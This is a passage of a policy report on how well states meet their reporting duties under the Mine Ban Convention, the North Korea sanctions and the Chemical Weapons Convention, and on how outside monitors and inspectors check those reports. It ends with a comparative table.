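The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of organisations that helped create the treaty, set up the Landmine Monitor in 1998. The Monitor publishes an annual report and country profiles, and it also covers states outside the treaty. *Landmine Monitor 2025* describes the project as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but says it is not a formal inspection regime. More than a dozen researchers collect public information on over 30 countries. They occasionally make field visits but do not report from war zones. Several treaty members, including Norway, Germany and Australia, help fund the Monitor.

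A second monitor, Mine Action Review, focuses on clearance. Its *2025 Baseline Assessment* (2025), published by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, draws on the annual reports, extension requests, and statements at treaty and UN meetings.

The Landmine Monitor relies mainly on governments' own reports for stockpiles and retained mines, so it can often check only whether the figures add up. Sri Lanka declared 7,339 retained mines for 2023 and said it had used up 2,304 in 2024. That should have left 5,035, but Sri Lanka declared 6,121. The Landmine Monitor suggested that Sri Lanka may have acquired more mines without reporting them. A counting error could also explain the extra 1,086.

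Tunisia's figures had a gap of 21 mines because Tunisia had used the mines over a longer period than the one the researchers were looking at. The Landmine Monitor could trace only 17 mines that Tunisia had used in 2024. The progress report gives 38 as the number used since Tunisia's previous report in 2023, and the difference is the missing 21.

Old figures are a bigger problem than wrong ones. Twenty-four states keep more than 1,000 mines each, for a total of 96,709, but this total includes old figures for Djibouti (2004), Kenya (2007), Tanzania (2008), Namibia (2009) and Venezuela (2011). These five states account for about an eighth of the total, and nobody outside their governments knows whether the mines still exist.

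Cambodia had reported keeping 1,056 mines, down from 1,464 the year before. In September 2025 it corrected the figure after three demining charities confirmed what they were holding. It explained that the charities kept the devices for training and that none contained explosives, so they were not mines under the treaty's definition. The campaign had complained that several states report harmless devices as mines, but Cambodia was not on its list of 13 such states.

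The monitors also make mistakes. The Landmine Monitor lists Oman among the states that have never reported using any of their retained mines, but its own table shows Oman using 30 in 2024. Official readers miss errors too. In the progress report, the committee on clearance gives Ukraine's remaining suspected land as 105,877 square metres. The regional figures are in square kilometres and add up to the same number, so one of the units is wrong by a factor of a million. The error is almost certainly in the total, since Ukraine is among the most heavily mined countries in the world.

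The campaigners need access to the reports to check them. In September 2025 the UN's online database of reports developed a fault, which prevented the Landmine Monitor from updating its section on reporting that year. Outside scrutiny would have suffered in the same way if every government had made its report private.

### When researchers accuse a government of using mines

Ukraine sent its report in 2025, so it counts as one of the 79. In January 2023, Human Rights Watch had reported that Ukrainian forces had apparently used thousands of rocket-fired antipersonnel mines in and around the city of Izium. The compliance committee began asking Ukraine about this the next month. Ukraine replied that it was checking the information. In April 2024 it said it had no verified information supporting the accusation, and in June it said its security service was investigating.

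Ukraine received antipersonnel mines from the United States in November and December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). President Zelenskyy publicly thanked the Americans for "essential mines". Yet Ukraine's report for 2024 declared a stockpile of 3,364,433 mines, the same number as every year since 2020, all of two types it had held for years. Ukraine says the war prevents it from checking its warehouses, some of which are in occupied territory or have been bombed. That is a good reason not to update the figure for its old stock, but it doesn't explain why the declared stockpile left out the new mines.

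In June 2025 Ukraine told the other parties that it had no information about any transfer of mines that meet the treaty's definition. A month later it announced that it would suspend the treaty for the duration of the war. The committee had no further contact with it that year. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that in December the parties rejected the suspension and reaffirmed that the treaty applies during armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including some delivered by drone.

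Outside evidence exposed conduct that Ukraine's annual reports would not have revealed and forced the government to respond on the record several times, but it did not stop the conduct. Ukraine was fighting an invasion by Russia, which uses mines extensively and has never joined the treaty, so criticism from campaigners was unlikely to weigh much against what the Ukrainian army wanted.

Yemen was more forthcoming, but this achieved little more. In November 2013 it confirmed allegations that its Republican Guard had used mines near the capital in 2011, and it sent the parties a report on the matter in 2014 and another in 2015. It referred the case to a military tribunal, but the country's internal conflict halted the proceedings, and they have not resumed.

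### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Poland's was the last, in February 2026, so all five had left before the April 2026 deadline.

All five had reported in 2025. Without them, that year's submission rate would have been 47 per cent instead of 48. The newest members may lower the rate further. Two of the three, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, are Pacific island states, and none of the ten Pacific island states that owed an annual report in 2025 had sent one.

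The loss of information matters more than the rate, because these governments are now acquiring the weapons the reports were meant to track. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. When it last reported, Finland already had 15,509 mines kept for training, more than any other party and enough to last almost two centuries at the 82 it used in 2024.

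The five governments may still announce what they buy, and the Landmine Monitor will keep covering them. But the Monitor's estimates for states outside the treaty can be very rough. It once estimated China's stockpile at 110 million mines. In 2014 China told the Monitor's researchers that it had fewer than five million, and they are still unsure how China calculated that figure.

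## North Korea sanctions: reports to the Security Council checked by a panel of experts

In December 2017 the UN Security Council ordered every UN member to report within 90 days on how it was carrying out new sanctions against North Korea. A year later, 66 of the 193 members (34 per cent) had done so. The Council had only requested reports under resolution 1540, yet 62 per cent of states had sent one within about seven months of the deadline.

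The low figure is surprising because the North Korea sanctions had an official checker. From 2009 to 2024, a Panel of Experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General investigated breaches and helped governments write their reports. It could ask questions, visit countries that agreed to receive it, and publish its findings, but it had no power to inspect ports or compel answers.

### What the Council requested and what it ordered

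The Council first imposed these sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and added to them over the next eleven years. The first resolution, 1718, gave states 30 days to report, and later resolutions allowed 90. Security Council Report's *SCA/6/06(9)* records the note sent to governments about the 30-day deadline.

The wording became firmer over time. Resolution 1718 called upon states to report, as did resolution 2270 ten years later (United Nations, 2016). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* instead "decides" that states "shall report". It also created further duties concerning oil and North Korean workers abroad.

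| Resolution | Report | Who owes it | When | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | Steps taken to carry out the sanctions | All UN members | Within 30 days | Calls upon |
| 2270 (2016) | Steps taken to carry out the sanctions | All UN members | Within 90 days, then on request | Calls upon |
| 2397 (2017) | Steps taken to carry out the sanctions | All UN members | Within 90 days, then on request | Decides |
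| 2397 | Refined petroleum supplied | Any state supplying it | Every 30 days | Decides, as a condition of being allowed to sell |
| 2397 | Crude oil supplied | Any state supplying it | Every 90 days | Decides |
| 2397 | Workers sent home, midterm | All UN members | By 22 March 2019 | Decides |
| 2397 | Workers sent home, final | All UN members | By 22 March 2020 | Decides |

Resolutions 2321, 2371 and 2375, adopted between resolutions 2270 and 2397, also led to reports. The chair of the committee that oversees the sanctions called reporting "an obligation under the relevant Security Council resolutions" in the UN Security Council's *Chair's statement* (2024). That is right for resolution 2397 but overstates how binding the earlier requests were.

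Governments also don't always notice the difference between a binding duty to report and a request. Egypt reported on resolution 2397 three days before the deadline, but the *Report of Egypt on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2397 (2017)* (Permanent Mission of Egypt to the UN, 2018) describes the binding duty as a request, saying that the Council "calls on all States to report". Since Egypt misread the wording, the firmer verb is unlikely to have affected its behaviour.

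### Five resolutions, fewer and fewer reports

The first count below comes from Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*, and the second comes from the UN Security Council committee's annual report, *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018).

| Resolution | Adopted | Reports due by | Received by 6 August 2018 | Received by late December 2018 | Submission rate |
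|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | 31 May 2016 | 110 | 111 | 58% |
| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | 28 February 2017 | 101 | 102 | 53% |
| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | 3 November 2017 | 82 | 84 | 44% |
| 2375 | 11 September 2017 | 10 December 2017 | 81 | 83 | 43% |
| 2397 | 22 December 2017 | 22 March 2018 | 60 | 66 | 34% |

(The rate divides the December count by all 193 UN members.)

States had had more time to report on the older resolutions, which explains part of the decline. But reporting fell even when measured at the same interval, about a year after adoption. States had submitted 82 reports on Resolution 2371 by 6 August 2018 and 66 on Resolution 2397 by late December. That is a fall of 16 reports, or eight percentage points, between two resolutions adopted less than five months apart.

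Late reports were not going to close the gap. Between August and December 2018, states submitted six more reports on the first four resolutions combined. More than two and a half years after the deadline for resolution 2270, 82 states had still not reported on it, and most of them were unlikely to report at all.

One likely reason for the fall is that three reports came due in under five months, and governments had to repeat much of the first two in the third. The severity of resolution 2397 may also have contributed, since a report on it had to cover oil, machinery, ships and workers.

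It's harder to say whether ordering reports instead of requesting them made any difference. Resolution 2270 requested reports, and 42 states had submitted them at some point in 2016, according to NK News' *Forty-two UN states file N. Korea sanctions reports so far*. Resolution 2397 ordered them, and 60 states had reported seven and a half months after it passed. The higher number may not be due to the order, because NK News, a specialist news site, expected more reports in the coming weeks and so probably made its count much sooner after the deadline. The safest reading is that ordering reports didn't prevent a low submission rate.

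Few states seem to have reported on time. In early 2017, around the time reports on resolution 2321 were due, only 37 states had filed anything that year on any of the North Korea resolutions, according to NK News' *37 states submit N. Korea sanctions implementation reports* (2017). That is 19 per cent of the UN's members. *Report of the United Kingdom on the implementation of resolution 2397 (2017)* (2018), from the UK's Permanent Mission to the UN, is dated one day before the deadline and numbered 43 in the committee's series for 2018. The numbers don't strictly follow the order in which reports arrive, but this one suggests that dozens of reports at most were on time.

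### Who was missing

In 2017, NK News named 23 of the 37 states that reported early. Ten were in Europe, eight in Asia or the Pacific, and four in the Americas (Canada, the United States, Peru and Uruguay). Uganda was the only African state, and none was in the Middle East. The 14 unnamed states may include a few more African or Arab states, but too few to change this regional pattern much, since Africa alone has 54 UN members.

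Some states on the list had dealings with North Korea, including Russia, Laos and Uganda, which had employed North Korean instructors to train its police. China was not among the 23 but may have been one of the other 14, and it has since reported to the committee on oil and workers. North Korea's two most important partners, China and Russia, have therefore both reported, but it is uncertain whether their reports are complete and true.

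Completeness varied too. Of the 37, NK News singled out Italy, Romania and Singapore for giving concrete examples of enforcement.

### How the Panel worked

The Panel had eight members, each covering a field such as missiles, customs, finance or shipping. In 2018 it visited 17 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and sent 387 letters. It gave the committee a midterm and a final report each year, and both then went to the Council and the public.

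The panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, which slowed drafting and sometimes left disagreements in the text. But their presence also made the panel's agreed findings hard to dismiss as the work of North Korea's enemies.

In Resolution 2397, the Council asked the Panel to help governments prepare their reports and directed it to watch closely how they carried out the limit on petroleum. These jobs could conflict, since a small foreign ministry might reasonably hesitate to ask an investigator for help with its reports. Still, the Panel had an advantage over the biological convention's support unit because it was allowed to compare the reports with other evidence.

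### The petroleum count

The petroleum notices are the best test of reporting accuracy under these sanctions, because tankers are large enough to see from space. In September 2017 the Council allowed North Korea to import two million barrels of refined petroleum a year from 2018 (United Nations, 2017). Three months later, resolution 2397 cut the limit to 500,000.

The committee relies on the sellers' own reports to track sales against the limit. A state that supplies petrol or diesel must notify the committee every thirty days of the amount and of everyone involved in the deal. The committee adds up the reported amounts and publishes the total by month and by supplying country. Its secretary warns all states when the total reaches 75 per cent of the limit (375,000 barrels) and again at 90 per cent (450,000). At 95 per cent (475,000), the secretary tells them that sales must stop for the rest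 of the year.

The running total includes only reported deliveries, so each notice from an honest supplier brings the end of the year's legal trade closer, while smuggled cargo isn't counted. The Council knew about the smuggling when it set up the system. In the resolution, it noted "with great concern" that North Korea was obtaining petroleum illegally through ship-to-ship transfers, in which one tanker pumps its cargo into another at sea. It also complained that North Korean ships were switching off their tracking signals.

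In July 2018 the United States told the committee that tankers had made at least 89 illicit deliveries to North Korean ports between January and the end of May. Imagery can show a tanker at a dock, and records give its capacity, but neither shows how full it was. The United States assumed the tankers were 90 per cent full to reach its estimate of nearly 1.37 million barrels. The other rows below repeat the calculation for emptier tankers.

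| How full the tankers were | Barrels delivered | Share of the annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,370,000 | 274% |
| 50% | 760,000 | 152% |
| One third | 507,000 | 101% |
| One quarter | 380,000 | 76% |

The estimate varies by a factor of more than three depending on how full the tankers were, which nobody outside the trade knew. Russia and China blocked the American request to declare the limit reached and asked for more information on the individual deliveries. Their doubts about the quantity were reasonable, but it would have been strange for smugglers to make 89 trips with tankers only a quarter full.

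But the quantity mattered less than both sides implied. Under the resolution, a sale is lawful only if the supplying state has notified the committee, so an unreported cargo breaks the rules however small it is and however far North Korea is below its limit. Anyone who accepted that unreported deliveries had taken place could conclude that the rules had been broken without knowing how full the ships were.

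The gap was wider by 2020. In July of that year, 43 governments, again led by the United States, told the committee that North Korea had received more than 1.6 million barrels through 56 illicit deliveries in the first five months. Russia and China had officially reported about 106,000 barrels for the same months. By the official count, deliveries had reached roughly a fifth of the annual limit, while the 43 governments believed they had already passed three times the limit. If their estimate was right, the official notices covered less than 7 percent of deliveries. Russia and China had blocked similar requests in both previous years. The committee works by consensus, so a single objection is enough to block a request.

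None of this proves that Russia or China submitted false figures. Each may have accurately reported the sales it had licensed. A tanker in the smuggling trade might belong to a company in one country, fly the flag of another and load from a ship that had left a third. The resolution covers supplies from a state's territory, by its nationals or on its ships, so several governments could each have had to report the same cargo, and each could have assumed, or preferred to assume, that another would do it. The reported total was still badly wrong, and the independent evidence couldn't correct it because Russia and China, the two official suppliers, were among the states that would have had to accept the correction.

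### The workers who were supposed to go home

Resolution 2397 also gave states until 22 December 2019 to send home almost all North Koreans earning money on their territory. Each state had to submit a midterm report giving the number who had left in the first year and, if fewer than half had left, explaining why.

Russia told the committee that the number of North Koreans with valid work permits had fallen from 30,023 to 11,490 during 2018. China said that more than half had left but gave no total, so its claim cannot be checked. Russia's figure was much more useful, but it counted permits, and a person can work without one.

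That weakness has since become more serious. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments, took over some of the Panel's work. According to its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), between 15,000 and 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia at the end of 2025, and the Russian government had set up a student visa scheme to disguise workers as students. If so, Russia could repeat its 2018 exercise today and report far too few workers even if it counted the work permits correctly.

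The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China. Subtracting China and Russia leaves 600 to 1,280 in the other countries. Even fully candid final reports from all of those countries would therefore have covered between one and two per cent of the workers. Submission rates count every state equally, so they are a particularly poor guide to compliance here.

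The outside estimate is also rough, with an upper end nearly three times its lower end. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) reported only the upper end, "around 100,000". Any of these figures would contradict a claim that all the workers had gone home, but they are too imprecise to show that a government had understated its numbers by a third.

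### What naming non-reporters achieved

The committee's website has a table showing which states have met each deadline, so any journalist or diplomat can see who has not reported. In resolution 2270, the Council also told the committee to give priority to states that had never sent a report. The committee has offered these states an optional checklist, and the Panel has written to them.

The committee posted the reports on its website, so outsiders such as NK News could count them. Publication may also have helped raise the number of reports on resolution 2270 from 42 in 2016 to 110 two years later. But in those years North Korea also tested its most powerful bomb and its first intercontinental missiles, and the United States was pressing governments everywhere to cut ties with it, so the effect of publication would be hard to isolate.

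By 2018, few new reports were coming in despite the committee's outreach. That year the committee held five regional meetings, three of them after the August count, and sent 358 communications on all subjects, including reporting, to 132 states and other recipients. In the months between the two counts, governments submitted 12 reports across all five resolutions, six of them on the newest resolution. In March 2024 the chair was still telling governments that "a large number" of them had yet to report.

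The resolution attaches no penalty to a missing report, so the main consequence was embarrassment, and a government listed in a table with a hundred others has little to be embarrassed about. Being named for a specific act is more embarrassing. Before publishing its 2026 report, the MSMT wrote to 35 countries about North Korean workers on their territory and gave them a chance to respond. It printed the replies that contained something new, and offered favourable publicity to governments that could show they had investigated or sent workers home. This seems a better use of publicity than a list of missing documents, though unlike the committee's table, it requires evidence of specific acts.

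### Russia's veto and the monitoring team

On 20 March 2024 the committee's chair, still trying to obtain those reports, told governments that she looked forward to an update in the Panel's next report. Eight days later Russia vetoed the resolution that would have extended the Panel's mandate, with thirteen Council members voting in favour and China abstaining. The Panel closed at the end of April.

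Russia argued that the Panel had come to rely on biased Western information, and it wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them. Russia's critics pointed out that the Panel had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia for use in Ukraine. Russia may have both distrusted the Panel's sources and wanted to stop the investigation, but only the second motive explains the timing of its veto well.

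The sanctions and the duties to report remain in force, but the body that resolution 2397 relies on to monitor the petroleum limit and help states with their reports no longer exists.

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. It draws on the governments' intelligence and on public sources. In a joint statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the eleven say the MSMT fills a "monitoring gap", and they ask the Council to restore the Panel with its old strength and structure.

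Unlike the Panel, the team has no mandate from the Council, and all of its members are allies or close partners of the United States. Any finding against Russia or China therefore comes from their rivals, whereas a Russian and a Chinese expert supported the Panel's agreed findings. North Korea calls the team's work illegal and also rejects the sanctions, so it would not accept the findings whoever wrote them, but who wrote them might matter to undecided governments in Africa or Asia.

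The team's reports are also narrower in scope. The first covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea from January 2024 to April 2025, and later ones covered cyber activity and overseas workers. Each is more detailed on its subject than a general survey could be. The Panel, however, returned to the same subjects every six months, including the petroleum total and the state of national reporting, so readers could track them over time.

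### Whether reporting changed after 2024

The submission figures do little to answer this. The Council has imposed no new sanctions on North Korea since December 2017, so no new general reports have come due, and the last fixed deadline, for the final reports on workers, passed in 2020. A state that ignored these duties before the Panel closed would have the same entry in the table afterwards.

The petroleum notices are the exception because they are due every month. Even there, a fall in the reported amount could mean that a supplier had sold less or that it had stopped reporting, and only an outside estimate can show which. In November 2024 the Open Source Centre, a research group in London, estimated from satellite images that Russia had supplied more than a million barrels since March, which would be over twice the annual limit in eight months. The tankers loaded at a Russian port, so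 Russia could not easily claim ignorance, as a government might about transfers on the high seas.

Other banned trade also appears to have grown. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a human rights group in Seoul and Data Desk, a British research group, found that exports of coal and minerals have recovered through a shipping network running through China and Russia. The end of UN monitoring may well have contributed, but North Korea had closed its borders during the pandemic, so some recovery was likely anyway. By 2024 Russia also needed North Korean shells and soldiers badly enough that a critical report from the panel's eight experts might not have changed its behaviour.

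## The Chemical Weapons Convention: verified and unverified reports under one treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to submit two reports a year. One covers the chemical industry, and inspectors can visit the plants to check it. The other covers programmes to protect people against chemical weapons, and nobody routinely checks it. Of the 90 governments that declared industrial activity for 2024, only 53 (59 per cent) sent information on their protection programmes in 2025.

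Both reports are compulsory and go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The parties and the secretariat are the same for both duties, though the reports differ in other ways that could also explain the gap in compliance. The biological convention has no inspectors, so it does not allow this comparison.

### What the two reports ask

Article VI of the treaty covers industry and relies on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while factories often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. Governments also list certain other plants that make organic chemicals, because some of them could be converted to make weapons. The declaration for each calendar year is due 90 days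 after the year ends. Governments with Schedule 1 facilities, or with plants that handle enough Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, must also declare each autumn their plans for the following year.

Article X(4) requires each party to report annually on its protective programmes, which might include gas masks, detectors and decontamination equipment. A government can mark this information as classified.

The two duties overlap slightly. Some governments make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals to test protective equipment, and Article VI requires them to declare the laboratories where they do this. Australia has one such laboratory in Melbourne, and the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) mentions changes to its inspection arrangements. Inspectors therefore see part of some protective programmes, but they do not check the Article X(4) report itself.

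### From declaration to inspection

Companies report their chemicals to the national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW for the government. The national authority compiles the figures into a declaration and sends it to the secretariat, which assesses it and notices if a government that declared something last year has sent no declaration this year.

Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, a government gets 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 plant. The inspectors tour the plant, read its records and may take samples. Suppose a company declared 100 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, but its records show 140. They put their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection and go through them with the government's representatives, who can explain the difference. If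 the declaration was wrong, the government sends an amendment. If the inspectors are still unsure, the OPCW's Director-General asks the government for clarification. He must tell the Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, if the doubt persists or the facts suggest a breach.

Governments have sent 2,588 documents through the OPCW's secure electronic system since 2014, most of them annual declarations and amendments (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW does not report the number of amendments separately, so outsiders cannot tell how often inspectors find errors.

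Inspectors can visit only a sample of the thousands of declared plants each year. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from the usual 241. A company that misstates its production could go years without a visit, but it can't know in advance when inspectors will come.

Other governments that have doubts can request a challenge inspection, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) for students lists among the OPCW's verification procedures. They can also ask for an explanation through the Executive Council, as five European governments did with Russia in March 2026.

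### How many industry declarations were due

According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 66 states had declared activity for 2025 and six had sent nil reports by the deadline of 31 March 2026. A year earlier the figures were 69 and seven. The OPCW does not publish the number of declarations due, and outsiders cannot work it out exactly because the treaty does not require nil reports.

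The best available denominator for the on-time rate is the number of states that eventually declare something. By the end of March 2026, 90 states had done so for 2024. They include all 66 states that were on time for 2025, so if the same 90 owed a declaration again, 73 per cent were on time. Three of the other 24 (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore) had warned the OPCW that they expected difficulties.

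| Activity in | Declared on time | Declared in all | Date of full count | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 85 | December 2023 | 80% |
| 2023 | 68 | 88 | December 2024 | 77% |
| 2024 | 69 | 90 | March 2026 | 77% |
| 2025 | 66 | 90 (assumed) | Not yet complete | 73% |

(The table leaves out nil reports. The first two rows come from the January edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).)

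This on-time rate falls as late declarations come in, because they increase the denominator. The June edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gave 83 per cent for 2024, dividing the 69 punctual declarations by the 83 received by the end of May. Seven more arrived later, the last from Kuwait on 30 March 2026, a day before the next annual deadline. The rate also overstates punctuality, because a government that sends one part of its declaration by the deadline counts as on time for all of it.

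The eventual submission rate is harder to determine, but it must be high. In its June 2025 report, the OPCW said it had contacted eight states that had declared activity for 2023 but nothing for 2024, to ask whether they still had anything to declare. Even if all eight did, and none of them was among the seven that reported later, the rate would be 90 of 98, or 92 per cent. This calculation leaves out any state that has an industry to declare but has never declared it. As of May 2025, only Tonga had failed to send the one-off initial declaration.

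Inspection has not always made governments declare on time. The OPCW began work in 1997, yet 48 states were late with their declarations for 2003 and 47 for 2007. In November 2007 the Executive Council asked states to declare on time, but 44 were still late for 2009. The number fell to 22 for 2013 and eight for 2018, then rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in the first weeks of the pandemic. The electronic system was introduced in 2014, at about the time of the first big improvement, and may have helped. But about four in ten of the governments that had declared for 2025 by late April 2026 still didn't use it.

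Punctuality also varies among the governments subject to inspection. Of the 37 that declared Schedule 2 or 3 plants for 2026, 34 (92 per cent) submitted their declarations for 2025 on time, compared with 32 of the other 53 (60 per cent). Some of the 53 have no plant to inspect. Bolivia, for example, declared only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals for 2024. But the 37 also include most of the big industrial economies, whose national authorities have more staff and experience.

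### Reports on protection

Sixty-nine of the 193 parties (36 per cent) sent information on their protective programmes in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Seventeen of the 69 reported that they had no programme. All 193 parties are the right denominator here, because the OPCW asks every party to report and wants "universal compliance". It complains of an "ongoing low rate of submissions", although 165 parties (85 per cent) have reported at least once since 1997.

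The reporting rate has been low for years. Among the 58 parties from Afghanistan to Ethiopia in alphabetical order, the share reporting each year has varied between 29 and 48 per cent since 2015, without a clear trend. Of these parties, 28 reported in 2015, 26 in 2022, 17 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. Five (Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, Colombia and Cuba) reported every year from 2015 to 2025, and 18 never reported in that period. The low figure for 2023 may partly reflect the OPCW's switch in 2024 from a July–June period to the calendar year for its annual report on these submissions (OPCW, 2025).

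The information on protection also has a deadline, but there is no on-time rate to compare with the one for industry, because the OPCW publishes only the year in which each government sent it, not the exact day as it does for industry. The share of reports due in a given year that eventually arrived is also unavailable, because a late report is counted in the year it arrives.

### Comparing the same governments

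Comparing 36 per cent with 92 per cent would exaggerate the difference in compliance between the two duties. The industry figure leaves out governments with no industry to declare, many of them small and poor, while the protection figure includes them. It is fairer to look at how the governments that declared their industry complied with the protection duty.

| Group of states | Number | Reported on protection in 2025 | Rate |
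|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | 193 | 69 | 36% |
| Declared industrial activity for 2024 | 90 | 53 | 59% |
| Declared a Schedule 1 facility for 2026 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Declared no industrial activity for 2024 | 103 | 16 | 16% |

The third row is probably the closest match, because a government that runs a laboratory for nerve agents is likely to also have a protective programme. The match is not exact, since some of these laboratories do medical or other research. In this group the shortfall falls to a quarter, or six states: Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea. All six sent their Schedule 1 declarations for 2026, five of them on time.

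This comparison still favours the industry duty somewhat, since the second and third groups consist of governments that complied with it, but it rules out a general inability to report. The Netherlands, which hosts the OPCW, sent its industry declaration for 2024 five days early. Like Japan and South Korea, it has plenty of officials who could write a few pages on gas masks and detectors.

### What else could explain the gap

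The strongest rival explanation is domestic law. Article VI requires governments to regulate their chemical industry, and Article VII requires them to pass the laws needed to carry out the treaty, especially criminal laws, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains. Where such laws exist, the national authority can demand figures from a company, which may face a penalty for refusing. The armed forces or the civil defence service usually hold the information on protection, and the national authority may have no power to demand it, just as many contact points under the biological convention have none. Industry declarations could therefore arrive more reliably than reports on protection even without inspections.

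Governments may also hesitate to describe their own soldiers' defences. They can classify the information, which should reduce this worry, and China has done so every time it has reported since 2016. Of the 58 states, only China did so in 2025, compared with five states in 2020. This suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle for the governments that report, though it may matter more to those that don't.

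The OPCW also treats the two reports differently. In 2025 it sent its reminder about industry declarations in January, ten weeks before the deadline, and then followed up with individual governments that had gone silent. Its request for information on protection is dated 8 May. It says it has reminded governments individually about that duty too, but it needs the industry declarations to decide where to send inspectors, so it has more reason to chase them. Part of the effect of verification may come from this need, because officials are more likely to send a report when they know someone is waiting to use it.

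The UK's record shows that neither duty is especially hard to meet. The government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* lists the report on protection alongside the other declarations and states that all met their deadlines.

The figures are consistent with verification raising the submission rate, but domestic law or the secretariat's attention could also have raised it. A cleaner test would be a case where inspectors started or stopped checking one report while everything else stayed the same. Verification's effect on accuracy is easier to see, because inspections can expose a false industry declaration but don't cover reports on protection.

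### What inspectors found in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors have verified that all 27 production facilities it declared were destroyed, according to the OPCW (2026). The chemicals that Syria declared and shipped abroad in 2014 have also been destroyed. The record looks complete, but only for the items Syria declared.

The OPCW set up a team to assess Syria's declaration, and OPCW (2026) refers to 26 outstanding issues with it. Inspectors could show that the declaration was inconsistent years before they could identify what it omitted, because the Assad government controlled the evidence and much of the country was at war.

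That government fell in December 2024, and its successors have let inspectors look further. A UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that at least two sites inspected in 2025 may be ones Syria should have declared (transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). At the time, conflict in the region had put further visits on hold. In May the OPCW reported that a team had found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new authorities say they lack the money and expertise to clear up the rest alone.

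Syria is an extreme case, and its military declaration went through a different procedure from the industry declarations. It also shows how much depends on access. Inspectors found the gaps in the declaration while a hostile government was still in power, which nobody managed with the Soviet Union's biological reports of the late 1980s. But they found the weapons only after the Syrian government fell, more than twelve years after Syria joined the convention.

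## Why reports are missing, late or thin

Legal obligation is a poor predictor of whether states report. Across the six regimes, states submitted between 34 and about 92 per cent of the reports that were legally required, and between 39 and 96 per cent of those that were only requested. The table has extra rows for the UN Register and for the second report under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Duty | Legal grade | Who must report | On time | Eventually | Public access | Independent check | Known false or misleading reports |
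|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Request | All UN members, once | 27% | 96% after 21 years | Yes | None | None known |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Political commitment | Parties, yearly | 35% | 60% | About a third | None | Soviet reports; Russia's 1992 declaration |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding | Parties, yearly | 44% | 69% after 15 months | About 70% | Trading partners' reports; ATT Monitor | British imports missing, 2015–21 |
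| UN Register | Request | All UN members, yearly | Unknown | 39% after 15 months | Yes | Trading partners' reports; SIPRI | American aircraft exports missing, 2022 |
| Mine Ban Convention | Binding | Parties, yearly | Unknown | 48% after 7 months | Yes | Landmine Monitor; Mine Action Review | Ukraine's new mines missing, 2024 |
| North Korea sanctions | Binding | All UN members, after each resolution | Unknown, but low | 34% after 9 months | Yes | UN panel until 2024, then the MSMT | None proved, but the petroleum total is far too low |
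| Chemical industry | Binding | Parties with declarable industry, yearly | 77% | About 92% after a year | No | Inspectors | None public |
| Protection against chemical weapons | Binding | All parties, yearly | Unknown | 36% | No | None | None known |

(The arms trade rows cover trade in 2024, and the North Korean row covers general reports on resolution 2397. Syria's false declaration concerned its chemical weapons, not its industry.)

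The eventual rates are hard to compare because they were counted after very different intervals. The last column lists only what outsiders have discovered, so "none known" may just mean that nobody has looked. Apart from the Soviet and Russian cases, all the problems in that column are in regimes where outsiders were comparing reports with other evidence.

### Two theories of why states fall short

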